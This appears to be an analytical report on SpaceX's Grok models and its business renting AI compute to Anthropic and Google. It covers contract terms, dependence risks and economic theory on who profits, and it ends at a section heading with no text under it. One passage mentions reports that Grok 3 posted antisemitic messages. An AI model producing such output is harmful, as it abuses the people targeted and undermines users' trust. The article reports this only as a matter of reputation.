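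Another reason SpaceX got so little from so much compute is that it put much of it into models nobody outside the company can use yet. In November 2025, Musk said Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. More parameters generally make a model more capable but also more expensive to train and run. In April 2026, he said Colossus II was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and another with 10 trillion.

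The models SpaceX has released are much smaller than the planned Grok 5, at least where their size is known. Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, a quarter as many as planned for Grok 5. In late June the version of Grok on X still ran on a model with 0.5 trillion, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). Size alone doesn't determine quality, and rivals rarely publish the size of their models, but SpaceX's largest investment in training has not yet improved its public ranking.

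### Did departures and changes of plan slow it down?

Several of the eleven researchers who founded xAI with Musk had left by February 2026, including Igor Babuschkin, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba. Losing people who know how a model works can delay the next one, but any estimate of how much this hurt Grok is a guess. The timing doesn't fit very well either, because Grok made its fastest progress between April and August, after they had left. Musk's complaint in March about how xAI was built suggests he thought the original organisation was part of the problem.

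SpaceX's changes to its plans for Grok are better documented than the effects of those changes. The company originally planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026, then released a series of smaller updates. In June Musk promised a new model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year. Since Grok 4.5, the only such model SpaceX appears to have released in the main Grok series is Grok 4.7. SpaceX made Grok 4.6 by training its predecessor further, and Grok 4.8 was still in testing in early December.

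His predictions about quality have been too optimistic as well. In August he said Grok 4.7 would arrive in three to four weeks and "exceed all current models". It took more than five weeks. Deutscher (2026) reported in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that, in SpaceX's own tests, the model beat Claude Fable 5.1 on legal work and chip design but trailed GPT-6 Astra on chip design.

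Missed deadlines are common in this industry, and most developers change their plans. These problems could plausibly have caused Grok's lag if they interrupted long training runs or moved engineers between projects too often. They could equally have resulted from the lag, since a company that is behind has more reason to promise quick fixes and try something new. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

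### Coding, customers and reputation

Grok was late to coding, one of the main things businesses pay AI companies for. When Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026, nearly three years after the first Grok, peers were somewhat surprised that SpaceX's AI unit was releasing products of value to businesses at all, according to *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*.

Cursor helped change this even before SpaceX owned it. SpaceX trained Grok 4.5 partly on Cursor's data, and the two companies introduced the model together. Records of how programmers work with an AI tool, including which suggestions they accept, are useful for training. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Grok 4.5, running in SpaceX's own coding tool, was level with GPT-5.5 and just below Claude Fable 5 on its index of coding agents. The quick improvement after adding Cursor's data is decent evidence that Grok had lacked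 something Cursor could supply, but it isn't proof, because SpaceX also moved to a larger base model at about the same time.

A lack of business customers is less clearly a cause of Grok's lag. lagoswriter (2026), in *As Grok flounders, SpaceX bets future on beating Big Tech at AI*, reposted an Ars Technica report from May that customers generally favoured models from competitors such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The obvious reason is that those models were better. Having few customers can then make the lag worse, because the company earns less money for research and sees fewer examples of real work. Access doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, since Grok 4.6 reached Google's business platform on August 21, nine days after SpaceX released it (Google Cloud, *Grok 4.6*).

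Grok probably loses some of those customers because of its reputation. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* mentions reports from July 2025, the week before Grok 4 came out, that Grok 3 had posted antisemitic messages. More than a year later, 9to5Mac still described SpaceX as repairing Grok's reputation. A company that puts a chatbot in front of its own customers has to worry about what the chatbot might write, however well it scores on tests.

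The developer Osmani liked Grok 4.5 and used it for fast, inexpensive work, but kept it to lower-stakes tasks until SpaceX published more about safety. That is one person's view, but it shows that a buyer can like a model and still limit its use. Reputation can't directly explain Grok's low test scores, since the tests measure only what the model does. It might have made researchers less willing to join the company, but that is conjecture.

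### What has SpaceX given up?

SpaceX closed its AI companions project in September and broke up the 60-person team behind its image and video generator, Grok Imagine, in November. IBTimes UK presents the cuts as SpaceX scaling back its AI division while expanding its data centre business.

The cuts narrowed the range of SpaceX's AI work, but neither project was central to competing with Claude or GPT on coding and office work. Video generation uses a lot of computing power, so ending it could free chips for training as easily as for tenants. SpaceX reportedly moved engineers to the main Grok model, which suggests that it was concentrating its effort rather than abandoning AI development.

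Musk's instruction to care about "revenue per GPU, not benchmarks" may be a more serious sign of retreat. SpaceX earns nothing from a chip training Grok 5 until it releases the model, but it could earn rent from Anthropic on the same chip immediately. If SpaceX applied the rule strictly, it would stop training large models, which it evidently hasn't done so far.

### What is SpaceX still building?

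Musk still says Grok 5 will put SpaceX in front. In August he said its training would draw on all the data SpaceX had produced in 25 years of engineering, with the aim of creating the world's best AI engineer. When asked on November 10 whether Grok 4.8 could beat Claude Opus 5.5, he said it could not and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece, but he thought Grok 5 should surpass it, perhaps in two or three months.

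That would mean a release in January or February 2027, about a year late. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google will probably have improved their models by then, so beating Opus 5.5 might not be enough to take the lead. As 新智元 notes, SpaceX has not published the final size of Grok 5 or how much computing power it is using to train it. The main evidence for the largest training runs is Musk's own statements, although SpaceX also told investors in its prospectus that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II.

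Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's finance chief, has said that the rental contracts leave enough capacity for the company's own models, a claim outsiders can at least check. Anthropic may be renting 545,000 to 805,000 GPUs by December, and Google has about 110,000. At 500,000 GPUs per gigawatt, those would use 1.3 to 1.8 gigawatts. SpaceX expects to have 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of the year, which would leave roughly 0.7 to 1.7 gigawatts for Grok, Cursor and smaller tenants.

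At the end of 2025, before it had any large tenants, SpaceX had 0.8 gigawatts of capacity in total. Even at the low end of the estimate, it would have almost that much left for itself and its smaller customers a year later. The estimate is rough, and some of the new chips may not be running yet, but Johnsen's claim looks credible.

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor is stronger evidence that it is still competing than a promise would be. SpaceX paid $60 billion in shares, about as much as it spent on data centres and other long-lived AI assets between the start of 2023 and September 2026. Cursor helps SpaceX train coding models, which it would have had little reason to buy help with if it only wanted to rent out computing power.

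Buying Cursor would have made some sense even if Grok never caught up, because Cursor was a fast-growing business that SpaceX could profit from. Paying in shares also left SpaceX's cash free for chips, and the price was only about 3% of SpaceX's value when it listed on the stock market. However, the joint work on Grok 4.5 and the use of Cursor's data suggest that SpaceX wanted more than the revenue.

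### Former contender, or contender with a second business?

SpaceX is better described as a contender with a second business. It is still training new models, has kept substantial computing power for them, and used Cursor to fix one of Grok's clearest weaknesses. It went from well behind to nearly level between April and August, and could plausibly do so again, especially if the new software works and one of the very large models turns out well.

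For now, SpaceX is a contender mainly because of what it is attempting, since Grok 4.7 trails the leaders by about 25 points on the current index. "Former contender" will be more accurate if Grok 5 slips well past February, if it arrives and is still far behind, or if SpaceX begins renting out the chips it now uses for its largest training runs.

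## Why do Anthropic and Google rent from a rival?

Anthropic rents from SpaceX because demand for Claude grew faster than its other suppliers could install chips, while SpaceX could deliver hundreds of thousands of chips within about two months. Google says it needs extra capacity while demand exceeds its plans. Both pay heavily for speed and now depend on a competitor. Anthropic depends on SpaceX far more than Google does, since its payments to SpaceX in the third quarter of 2026 equalled about half of its total compute spending.

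### Why was Anthropic short of computing power?

At the end of 2025, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $9 billion. By early April 2026 it had passed $30 billion, according to company announcements collected in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Data centres take years to plan and build, so no supplier was likely to have enough spare computing capacity to match that growth.

A developer that runs out of chips has to limit how much customers can use its models, answer them more slowly or turn business away. This is especially costly for Anthropic because it loses sales immediately when businesses that pay for what they use hit a limit. Those businesses provided about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

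Anthropic's most urgent need seems to have been computing power to run Claude for existing customers. The Deep Dive reported in May that the Colossus capacity would go mainly to inference for Claude subscribers. Moving subscribers to Colossus frees chips elsewhere, which could still help Anthropic train new models. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, only about a quarter of the roughly $9 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure.

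SpaceX's main advantage was speed. Anthropic had the capacity within about two months of signing, sooner than a new data centre could have opened even at SpaceX's own pace of 91 to 122 days for a first cluster. Anthropic had ordered plenty of capacity elsewhere, but much of it would arrive later. For example, about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips will not start to arrive until 2027, according to the investment firm inter.capital.

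Sean Cray, an analyst at the credit rating agency Moody's, also said that SpaceX can charge a premium to customers who need computing power immediately (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*).

One likely reason Anthropic was willing to pay is that waiting until 2027 for cheaper chips could easily have cost it more in lost sales than it would have saved in rent. Between the second and third quarters, its spending on compute and infrastructure rose by $4.3 billion and its revenue by $5.4 billion, or about $1.26 of added revenue for each added dollar of spending. That ratio doesn't measure what the SpaceX chips earned, since some of the revenue would have come anyway and some of the spending was on research.

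### How heavy is the SpaceX bill?

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is about $5.7 billion a month, so the full SpaceX fee of $3.1 billion would take 55% of it.

The comparison overstates the burden if Anthropic is still growing, because the fee starts in December but the revenue is from July to September. The fee is fixed, so its share of revenue falls as revenue rises. A year at the new rate costs $37.2 billion, which the table compares with three possible totals for Anthropic's revenue in the four quarters after September 2026. The two growth cases come from *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

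| Revenue growth | Revenue over four quarters | SpaceX fee as a share |
|---|---|---|
| None | $68 billion | 55% |
| Slows by about two thirds each quarter | $82 billion | 46% |
| Stays at 47% a quarter | $194 billion | 19% |

The middle case assumes growth keeps slowing, as it did from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The last case is hard to rely on, since Anthropic would have to grow from $17 billion a quarter to nearly $79 billion within a year.

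Opinions differ on how long the slowdown will last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames mostly temporary problems, including users' dislike of several Claude models and strong competition from OpenAI, and expects growth to pick up again. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, also considers that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products may be close to saturation. Price cuts and contractual discounts played a small part, reducing third-quarter growth by about $600 million.

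### Did short-term compute cause Anthropic's loss?

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. To explain the loss, it singled out $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so headlines that blame only compute omit an important cause.

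Still, Anthropic said the short-term compute costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year deals. The company's adjusted operating margin, which excludes the donation charges and stock-based pay, fell from 19% to 15%, and Anthropic attributed the drop mainly to short-term compute. If the $5.0 billion of capacity had cost 11% less, Anthropic would have had no operating loss.

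Anthropic did not name the supplier, but it was very probably SpaceX, whose reported income from Anthropic that quarter was $5.03 billion. Cape Fear Advisors point out the match but do not equate the two amounts, because neither company has done so in its filings.

The larger worry is that Anthropic has committed to pay about $895 billion in future, mostly for compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments.

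Most of this is due years from now, and about $214 billion of it depends on conditions that suppliers have not yet met or on contracts that one side can end. Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion in the year after September 2026. That is slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue, so if revenue did not grow, the company would have to use its reserves to pay its suppliers, even before salaries and other costs. It could do so for a while, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

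Anthropic's customers have promised much less. By the end of June, they had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services, and many can reduce their usage with little or no notice, so Anthropic has a reason to pay extra for capacity it can cancel. If demand for Claude falls, it can give up the SpaceX chips within months, though its largest long-term bills will continue into the 2030s.

### How much of Anthropic's computing comes from SpaceX?

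Anthropic also rents from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The minimum payments below come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and the end dates come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| Supplier | Commitment | End date | Approximate cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | $17 billion |
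| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | $37 billion |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | $11 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | $7 billion |

(SpaceX's yearly cost is the full fee. The others are averages, and actual payments will vary because Anthropic pays as capacity arrives.)

The first two totals are almost the same, but Google's is a minimum and SpaceX's is a maximum. Anthropic must pay Google's minimum even if it uses less, and it can end the agreement only if Google seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. The same applies to Amazon and, except for capacity that never arrives, to Microsoft. Anthropic can avoid paying most of SpaceX's total by ending that agreement early.

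SpaceX's share of Anthropic's computing spending therefore depends on the period. In the third quarter, SpaceX accounted for $5.0 billion of the $9.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure, or about half. At the full rate, Anthropic will spend slightly more per year on SpaceX than its average annual minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. But SpaceX accounts for only about 4% to 7% of the money Anthropic is certain to owe these four suppliers, based on the earlier estimate of $12 billion to $22 billion in firm payments to SpaceX from December.

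Anthropic plans to replace its short-term compute with cheaper capacity, partly through a project called Anthropic Direct. Partners will provide and manage the buildings and power, and Anthropic will lease the chips. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest.

Cape Fear Advisors expect SpaceX to be the first supplier Anthropic drops, because it is the most expensive per month and the easiest to leave. That makes sense if the replacements arrive on time and demand grows slowly. If demand grows quickly, Anthropic may need SpaceX as well as the replacements. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic will need even more compute than it has ordered.

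### Why does Google need someone else's chips?

Google's need is more surprising because it designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and is by some estimates the world's largest owner of AI computing power. The Next Web reported in June that Google planned capital expenditure of more than $180 billion in 2026 and expected a significant increase in 2027. The SpaceX fee, about $11 billion a year, is only about 6% of the 2026 figure.

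Google said it needed "bridge capacity" because demand for Gemini Enterprise, a platform businesses use to build and run AI agents, had been even higher than it expected. It called the agreement "short-term" and "timely".

Although the contract can run to June 2029, Google can leave early in 2027, so it can treat the deal as a stopgap without predicting exactly when its own data centres will catch up. The size of the deal also fits this explanation, since it is too small to replace Google's own building programme. Musk's claim in November that Google wanted more capacity suggests that the shortage had not ended, although he has an obvious interest in saying so.

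Google did not explain why it wanted Nvidia chips in particular. The blog post *SpaceX GPU Deal with Google Cloud is About Enterprise Nvidia Compute Demand* (2026) argues that Google's business customers want them. This is plausible, because many companies have written their AI software for Nvidia's chips and would have to adapt it for TPUs. The post also suggests that Google wanted to serve customers who might otherwise have gone to another cloud provider.

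These are guesses about Google's motives, and the first goes beyond what Google has said. TechRepublic's *Google-SpaceX $30B Compute Deal Raises Cloud Buyer Questions* (2026) notes that Google has not said whether the deal will expand its wider cloud services. If the chips serve only Gemini Enterprise, businesses that want to rent Nvidia GPUs directly may not benefit.

Another, simpler possibility is that Google needed capacity by October 2026 and could not be very particular about the type of chip. SpaceX had a large block of Nvidia chips to offer.

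### What are the risks of renting from a competitor?

Anthropic was already renting compute from competitors. Its prospectus warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft need compute for their own AI products and could "prioritize their own compute needs". It also warns that they could use what they learn about Anthropic's business to compete with it. The prospectus makes these points about those three companies, but the same reasoning applies to SpaceX.

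Amazon, Google and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic, so they lose money if it does badly, but SpaceX's main financial interest in Anthropic is the rent.

#### Losing the chips at short notice

After the initial periods end in early 2027, SpaceX can take its chips back with 90 days' notice. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, changes to its systems and slower service. The estimate assumed the original $1.25 billion monthly fee. If the cost has grown in proportion to the fee, it is now about $7 billion to $12 billion.

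Anthropic could probably afford that, but finding replacement chips in three months would be harder. In July, Meta was reportedly in talks to rent Anthropic up to $10 billion of computing power over two years, or about $420 million a month, less than a seventh of the new SpaceX fee. Some of the capacity Anthropic has ordered may also arrive late. Cape Fear Advisors reports that $34.9 billion of Anthropic's agreement with the neocloud Lambda will end if Lambda fails to secure a lease on a building, and that another supplier, Nscale, still has to obtain financing.

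Anthropic's software makes it easier to move work between suppliers. Forlini describes a system that took years to build and divides work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It lets Anthropic use whatever capacity is available, but it can't add capacity during a shortage.

SpaceX has tried to reassure customers that it won't need the chips back, stating in its prospectus that it had enough capacity for both its own models and its contracts, as quoted in *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. But Musk has said that SpaceX might need the computing power back if supplies became very tight. SpaceX would then be most likely to reclaim the chips when Anthropic would find them hardest to replace.

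#### Higher prices

SpaceX could also demand a higher fee before 2029 by threatening to use its right to cancel. The threat is credible only if another customer would pay at least as much, or if SpaceX could earn more by using the chips itself.

Anthropic can also threaten to cancel. Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that customers could leave if cheaper capacity became available. Both sides have the same right to cancel, so whichever has better alternatives at the time will be in the stronger position.

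Musk thinks those alternatives are disappearing. On October 25 he wrote that lenders had almost completely stopped financing companies without substantial revenue from businesses other than AI data centres, and predicted that many neoclouds would fail. If he is right, Anthropic will have fewer places to rent computing power. But Musk has a stake in the matter, because SpaceX competes with neoclouds and has the other revenue he says lenders require.

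#### Confidential information

To run Claude at Colossus, Anthropic has to put copies of the model on SpaceX's machines. Anthropic keeps all rights to its models and data, which would give it a strong legal case if SpaceX copied them. But those rights can't prevent copying, so Anthropic also has to rely on technical protection.

Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026) connects this risk with distillation, in which a company sends many prompts to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. During his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk acknowledged that AI companies generally do this to one another. But a company can distill a rival's model through ordinary accounts, without hosting it, so renting from SpaceX adds little to this risk.

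Even if SpaceX can't read Anthropic's data, hosting Claude probably lets it see how much power the machines use and how much traffic they handle, which would give it some idea of demand for Claude. Begeek also suggests that SpaceX's engineers could learn how to build and run data centres for a fast-growing AI developer. That knowledge would help SpaceX attract other tenants as well as improve Grok.

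SpaceX is unlikely to steal a tenant's model while rentals bring in billions of dollars a quarter, because theft would expose it to lawsuits and could drive away every other tenant.

### Would Musk cut Anthropic off?

Musk has given Anthropic reason to worry. He once called its AI "misanthropic and evil", according to IBTimes UK, and in September 2025 he said the company could not win. He has also sued OpenAI, another competitor.

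In July 2026, Musk conceded that Anthropic was the leader in AI and promised never to cut it off in a way that would seriously hurt it. Begeek reported that he supported this with examples from his other companies. Tesla said in 2014 that it would not sue people who used its patents in good faith, and it later opened its charging network to other carmakers. SpaceX launches satellites for companies that compete with Starlink, and Musk says it does not overcharge them or impose unfair terms.

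The satellite launches are the most relevant example, because those competitors depend on SpaceX and can't easily switch to another provider. The launches show that Musk will do business with a rival when it is profitable. They are weaker evidence of what he would do if SpaceX needed the same equipment itself. A chip running Claude can't train Grok at the same time, while launching a competitor's satellites doesn't usually prevent Starlink from growing.

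His promise also leaves SpaceX a lot of room to cancel. He made it in a public statement, while the right to cancel is in the contract. SpaceX could give the full 90 days' notice and argue that Anthropic had enough time to move, even if the move was expensive.

SpaceX's finances protect its tenants better than Musk's goodwill does. Anthropic supplied more than a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, and SpaceX needs the money to help pay for its new data centres. That protection would weaken if Grok 5 sold well enough for SpaceX to use the chips profitably itself, or if another tenant offered more for them.

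Google is at less risk than Anthropic. It rents far fewer chips, has a huge supply of its own and can easily afford the fee. If SpaceX ended the agreements, Google might have to limit the growth of Gemini Enterprise for a time, but Anthropic could have to replace several hundred thousand GPUs while its customers were still using them.

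## When does owning computing power earn more than owning a leading model?

Owning computing power earns more than owning a model when chips are scarce and the owner's model trails its rivals, as SpaceX's did in 2026. Renting out chips was therefore a sensible choice for SpaceX, but that doesn't make data centres the better business in general. CoreWeave, which does little except rent out chips, is losing money, as are OpenAI and, by a small margin, Anthropic. Nvidia, which designs the chips that most of the industry uses, makes by far the largest profits in AI.

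### When should an owner rent out a chip?

SpaceX can use each of its chips for Grok or rent it to someone else. What it originally paid for the chip doesn't matter to this choice, because the money is gone either way, and the electricity bill is about the same. What matters is the opportunity cost, meaning what the chip would have earned in its best alternative use. SpaceX should rent out a chip when:

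**R > C + p × G ÷ (1 + d)^t**

- **R** is the rent.
- **C** is the income SpaceX would lose now from Grok and its other products by giving up the chip.
- **G** is the extra profit from a better model, if training succeeds.
- **p** is the chance that it succeeds.
- **d** is the yearly discount rate, which reflects how much less the company values money that comes later.
- **t** is the number of years it has to wait.

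If the tenant is a competitor, the owner should also subtract from the rent any sales it expects to lose because the tenant's model improves. This amount was probably small for SpaceX in 2026, since Grok had few sales.

A hypothetical company has 100,000 GPUs that it could either rent out for six months or use to train a new model. The GPUs serve no users in the meantime, so C is zero. A successful model would add $10 billion of profit, arriving a year later than the rent, and the company's discount rate is 20%. The table shows how likely success must be for training to be the better choice.

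| Rent per GPU-hour | Rent given up | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | $1.3 billion | 16% |
| $5.30 | $2.3 billion | 28% |
| $11.50 | $5.0 billion | 60% |

(The three rents are a conservative market price from August, Anthropic's June terms and Google's contract. Everything else is invented.)

A training run that makes sense at the ordinary market price can therefore be a mistake at the price Google pays. The value of the new model matters just as much. If the model would be only the fifth best available and add $2 billion instead of $10 billion, that gain would be worth about $1.7 billion today. At Anthropic's June price, the company should then rent out the chips even if training is certain to work.

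This also explains how SpaceX and Anthropic can both gain from the same deal. A chip is worth more to a developer if customers already prefer that developer's model, so Anthropic can pay SpaceX more than SpaceX could earn by using the chip for its own models, and still earn more than it pays.

G is the hard part to estimate. A company that compares each training run only with the next six months of rent might never train anything, and would fall further behind each time it chose the rent. The value of Grok 5 should include the better starting point it would give Grok 6, and could also include its help with the research itself. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it will lose to rivals if that plan fails. If so, a leading model is worth much more to its owner than the revenue from subscriptions.

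But nobody can measure that value in advance, so a company can justify almost any amount of training by assuming a large enough G. That is a good argument for a blunt rule like Musk's, because engineers who have to show revenue can't defend an idle cluster by what it might produce one day.

### Why can revenue per GPU mislead?

Musk's measure counts revenue that has already arrived, and most of the computing behind a leading model hasn't earned anything yet. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show how large the difference is. Its revenue was $16.3 billion and serving customers cost $2.4 billion, which gives the 85% margin in the headline of Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. All of its compute and infrastructure together, including training, cost $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute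 and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). (Kahn reports a higher figure, $9.7 billion, for research compute alone. That is more than the total, so it probably includes other research costs.)

Each dollar Anthropic spent on serving customers therefore brought in about $6.80, while each dollar it spent on compute overall brought in $1.82. Moving every training chip to serving customers would greatly increase revenue, but only for a few months, until competitors released better models.

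Following this measure would also have been a mistake for Anthropic in early 2025. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the company was then earning only about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure. By Musk's standard, it could not pay for its GPUs and was headed for bankruptcy or the rental business. By the second quarter of 2026, it was earning $2.08 per dollar. This judgment relies on hindsight. xAI was also spending far more than it earned in 2025, and its bet has not succeeded so far, so nobody could have used revenue per GPU to tell the two companies apart.

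Another problem is that the measure is an average, while the decision to rent out a chip depends on how much revenue that chip adds. Suppose 50,000 GPUs serve a chatbot's users and bring in $200 million a month, or $4,000 each. The first 40,000 handle nearly all the traffic. The other 10,000 only shorten the wait at busy times, and without them the company would lose $10 million in revenue a month, or $1,000 per GPU. If each GPU rents for $3,000 a month, the company would gain $20 million a month by renting out those 10,000, even though its average revenue per GPU is higher than the rent.

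After that, the chatbot's revenue per GPU would rise from $4,000 to $4,750. It would rise just as much if the rent were only $500 and giving up the chips were a mistake. A team that Musk judges by this number can raise it by handing back chips, even if no one has a better use for them.

In the third quarter, Anthropic earned $1.72 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. It gained only about $1.25 of revenue for each dollar it added to that spending during the quarter. This rough comparison suggests that Anthropic's newest chips are earning it less than the earlier ones.

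#### A rough figure for SpaceX

SpaceX hasn't published how much its own AI products earn per GPU, but the estimates in earlier sections allow a guess. With a full quarter of Cursor's revenue, those products would bring in about $1.6 billion a quarter, excluding advertising. By the end of December, SpaceX may have 350,000 to 850,000 GPUs that its two big tenants aren't using. That comes to about $640 to $1,540 a month per GPU, compared with $3,850 under Anthropic's June terms and $8,360 under Google's contract.

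The estimate is probably too generous to SpaceX's products because Cursor also sells access to other companies' models, including OpenAI's, which run on other companies' chips. But many of SpaceX's GPUs are training Grok 5 and can't be expected to earn anything yet. On current income alone, renting is clearly better. Whether SpaceX is right to keep so many chips for itself depends almost entirely on how good Grok 5 turns out to be.

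### What does economic theory predict?

In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), the English economist David Ricardo argued that expensive grain caused high farmland rents, not the reverse, as many people believed. He wrote that "a rent is paid because corn is high". When a growing population needs more grain, farmers start to use poorer land, and the price has to cover the cost of farming the worst land in use. Farmers on better land can grow the same grain for less, and their landlords collect the difference.

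Anthropic can pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month because businesses pay so much for Claude. Each GPU-hour costs SpaceX about $1.60 to $2.50, based on Cape Fear Advisors' two estimates of construction costs. That includes interest, running costs and depreciation over five years, and assumes tenants rent every chip. Under Anthropic's June terms, SpaceX received about $3 to $4 per GPU-hour above that cost. It gets $9 to $10 above cost from Google, or roughly four fifths of Google's fee.

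Only part of that is scarcity rent. SpaceX's shareholders would want some profit even if chips were plentiful, and customers normally pay extra for a short contract, just as a hotel room costs more per night than an apartment. Anthropic probably doesn't expect to pay that premium for long, since it wrote in its filing that short-term compute "currently" costs more (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

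Unlike the supply of farmland, the supply of computing power can grow, because Nvidia makes more chips every quarter. Most of what SpaceX earns above its costs is what the economist Alfred Marshall, in 1890, called "quasi-rent", or income from machines that are scarce only until manufacturers can build more.

Ricardo's theory explains why something scarce earns money. In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), David Teece, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, examined who earns the money when a new product needs several things at once. He noted that inventors often earn less from their inventions than other companies do. One example was EMI, a British company that developed the CT scanner. Hospitals that bought a scanner also needed training and servicing, which larger medical companies such as General Electric were better able to provide. EMI left the business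 within eight years of bringing the scanner to the American market.

Teece used the term "complementary assets" for things like training and servicing. He argued that when rivals can easily copy an invention, most of the profit goes to whoever owns the complementary assets that are hard to obtain. If rivals can't copy it, the inventor can keep the profit and buy whatever else it needs.

AI models are fairly easy to imitate, at least for a company with enough chips and good researchers, so Teece's argument seems to favour the owners of data centres. But he also distinguished between specialised assets, which suit one product, and generic ones, which work for many. A data centre full of Nvidia GPUs is generic, which is why SpaceX could rent it out so quickly, but Anthropic can run Claude just as well in another company's data centre. Owners of generic assets usually have little bargaining power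 because their customers can go elsewhere, but SpaceX has a lot for now because its customers have almost no alternatives.

Both theories predict that income will go to whatever is hardest to replace. In late 2026, the main inputs compare roughly as follows:

| Input | How hard is it to replace? |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's chips | Very hard for most buyers. Anthropic and Google can also use Google's own chips |
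| Electric power | Hard. Grid connections can take years, though gas turbines are faster |
| Data centre buildings | About five months at SpaceX's fastest, or around two years by the industry benchmark |
| A leading model | Rivals may need only months to match it, but customers lose quality if they switch before then |
| A trailing model | Easy. Customers can choose several better ones |

SpaceX buys the first of these from Nvidia, has much of the second, and owns the third outright. Its model belongs in the last row.

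### Who earns the money?

The accounts of companies along the supply chain are a reasonable test of these predictions. The figures are for the third quarter of 2026, except that Nvidia's quarter ended on October 25 and the figures for Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), are from a year earlier.

| Company | Main business | Revenue | Growth in a year | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
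| Nvidia | Chips | $115.8 billion | 103% | 67% |
| AWS (2025) | Cloud computing | $33.0 billion | 20% | 35% |
| CoreWeave | Renting out GPUs | $3.7 billion | 168% | 6% |
| Anthropic | Models | $17.0 billion | 1,127% | −3% |
| OpenAI | Models | About $10 billion | Not published | About −135% |

NVIDIA's results come from its own reporting, CoreWeave's from *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026), and Anthropic's growth rate from MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). OpenAI is still private, so its row relies on press reports. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at 1.7 times OpenAI's, and *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives OpenAI's operating loss as $13.5 billion.

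Nvidia made $77.5 billion in operating income in one quarter. Over roughly the same period, CoreWeave, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI segment lost more than $13 billion combined. This fits the theory well, since Nvidia's chips are the hardest input to replace. It also means that most of the profit goes to the chip supplier rather than to the owners of data centres or models, the two assets SpaceX has been choosing between.

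The contrast is a little exaggerated. Nvidia counts the full price of a chip as revenue when it sells it, while the buyer spreads the cost over about five years, so a boom improves the seller's results immediately. Some of the money also comes from investors rather than AI users. According to Huxiu, OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion this year, 80% more than it forecast at the start of the year.

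#### Why does CoreWeave earn so little?

CoreWeave's operating margin of 6% is the clearest evidence that renting out chips is not inherently lucrative. Its revenue is growing quickly, but in the third quarter it paid $846 million in interest, four times its operating income of $207 million. It owed $46.9 billion at the end of September.

SpaceX's AI segment had almost the same margin, but for a different reason. It also has to pay for developing Grok, whereas CoreWeave has no such model. CoreWeave has sold most of its capacity in advance, and its backlog of $132.5 billion in contracted revenue equals about nine years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. Long contracts protect it if rents fall, but they probably also prevent it from charging most of its customers today's high prices. SpaceX charges very high fees but has very little certainty about future revenue.

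AWS has a much higher margin, but that is little evidence about the margins on GPU rentals. AWS also sells storage, databases and other software that customers find hard to leave, and much of its equipment is older and cheaper than new GPUs. If anything, its results suggest that renting out computing power is most profitable when the company also sells services beyond the data center and its hardware.

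#### What do investors think?

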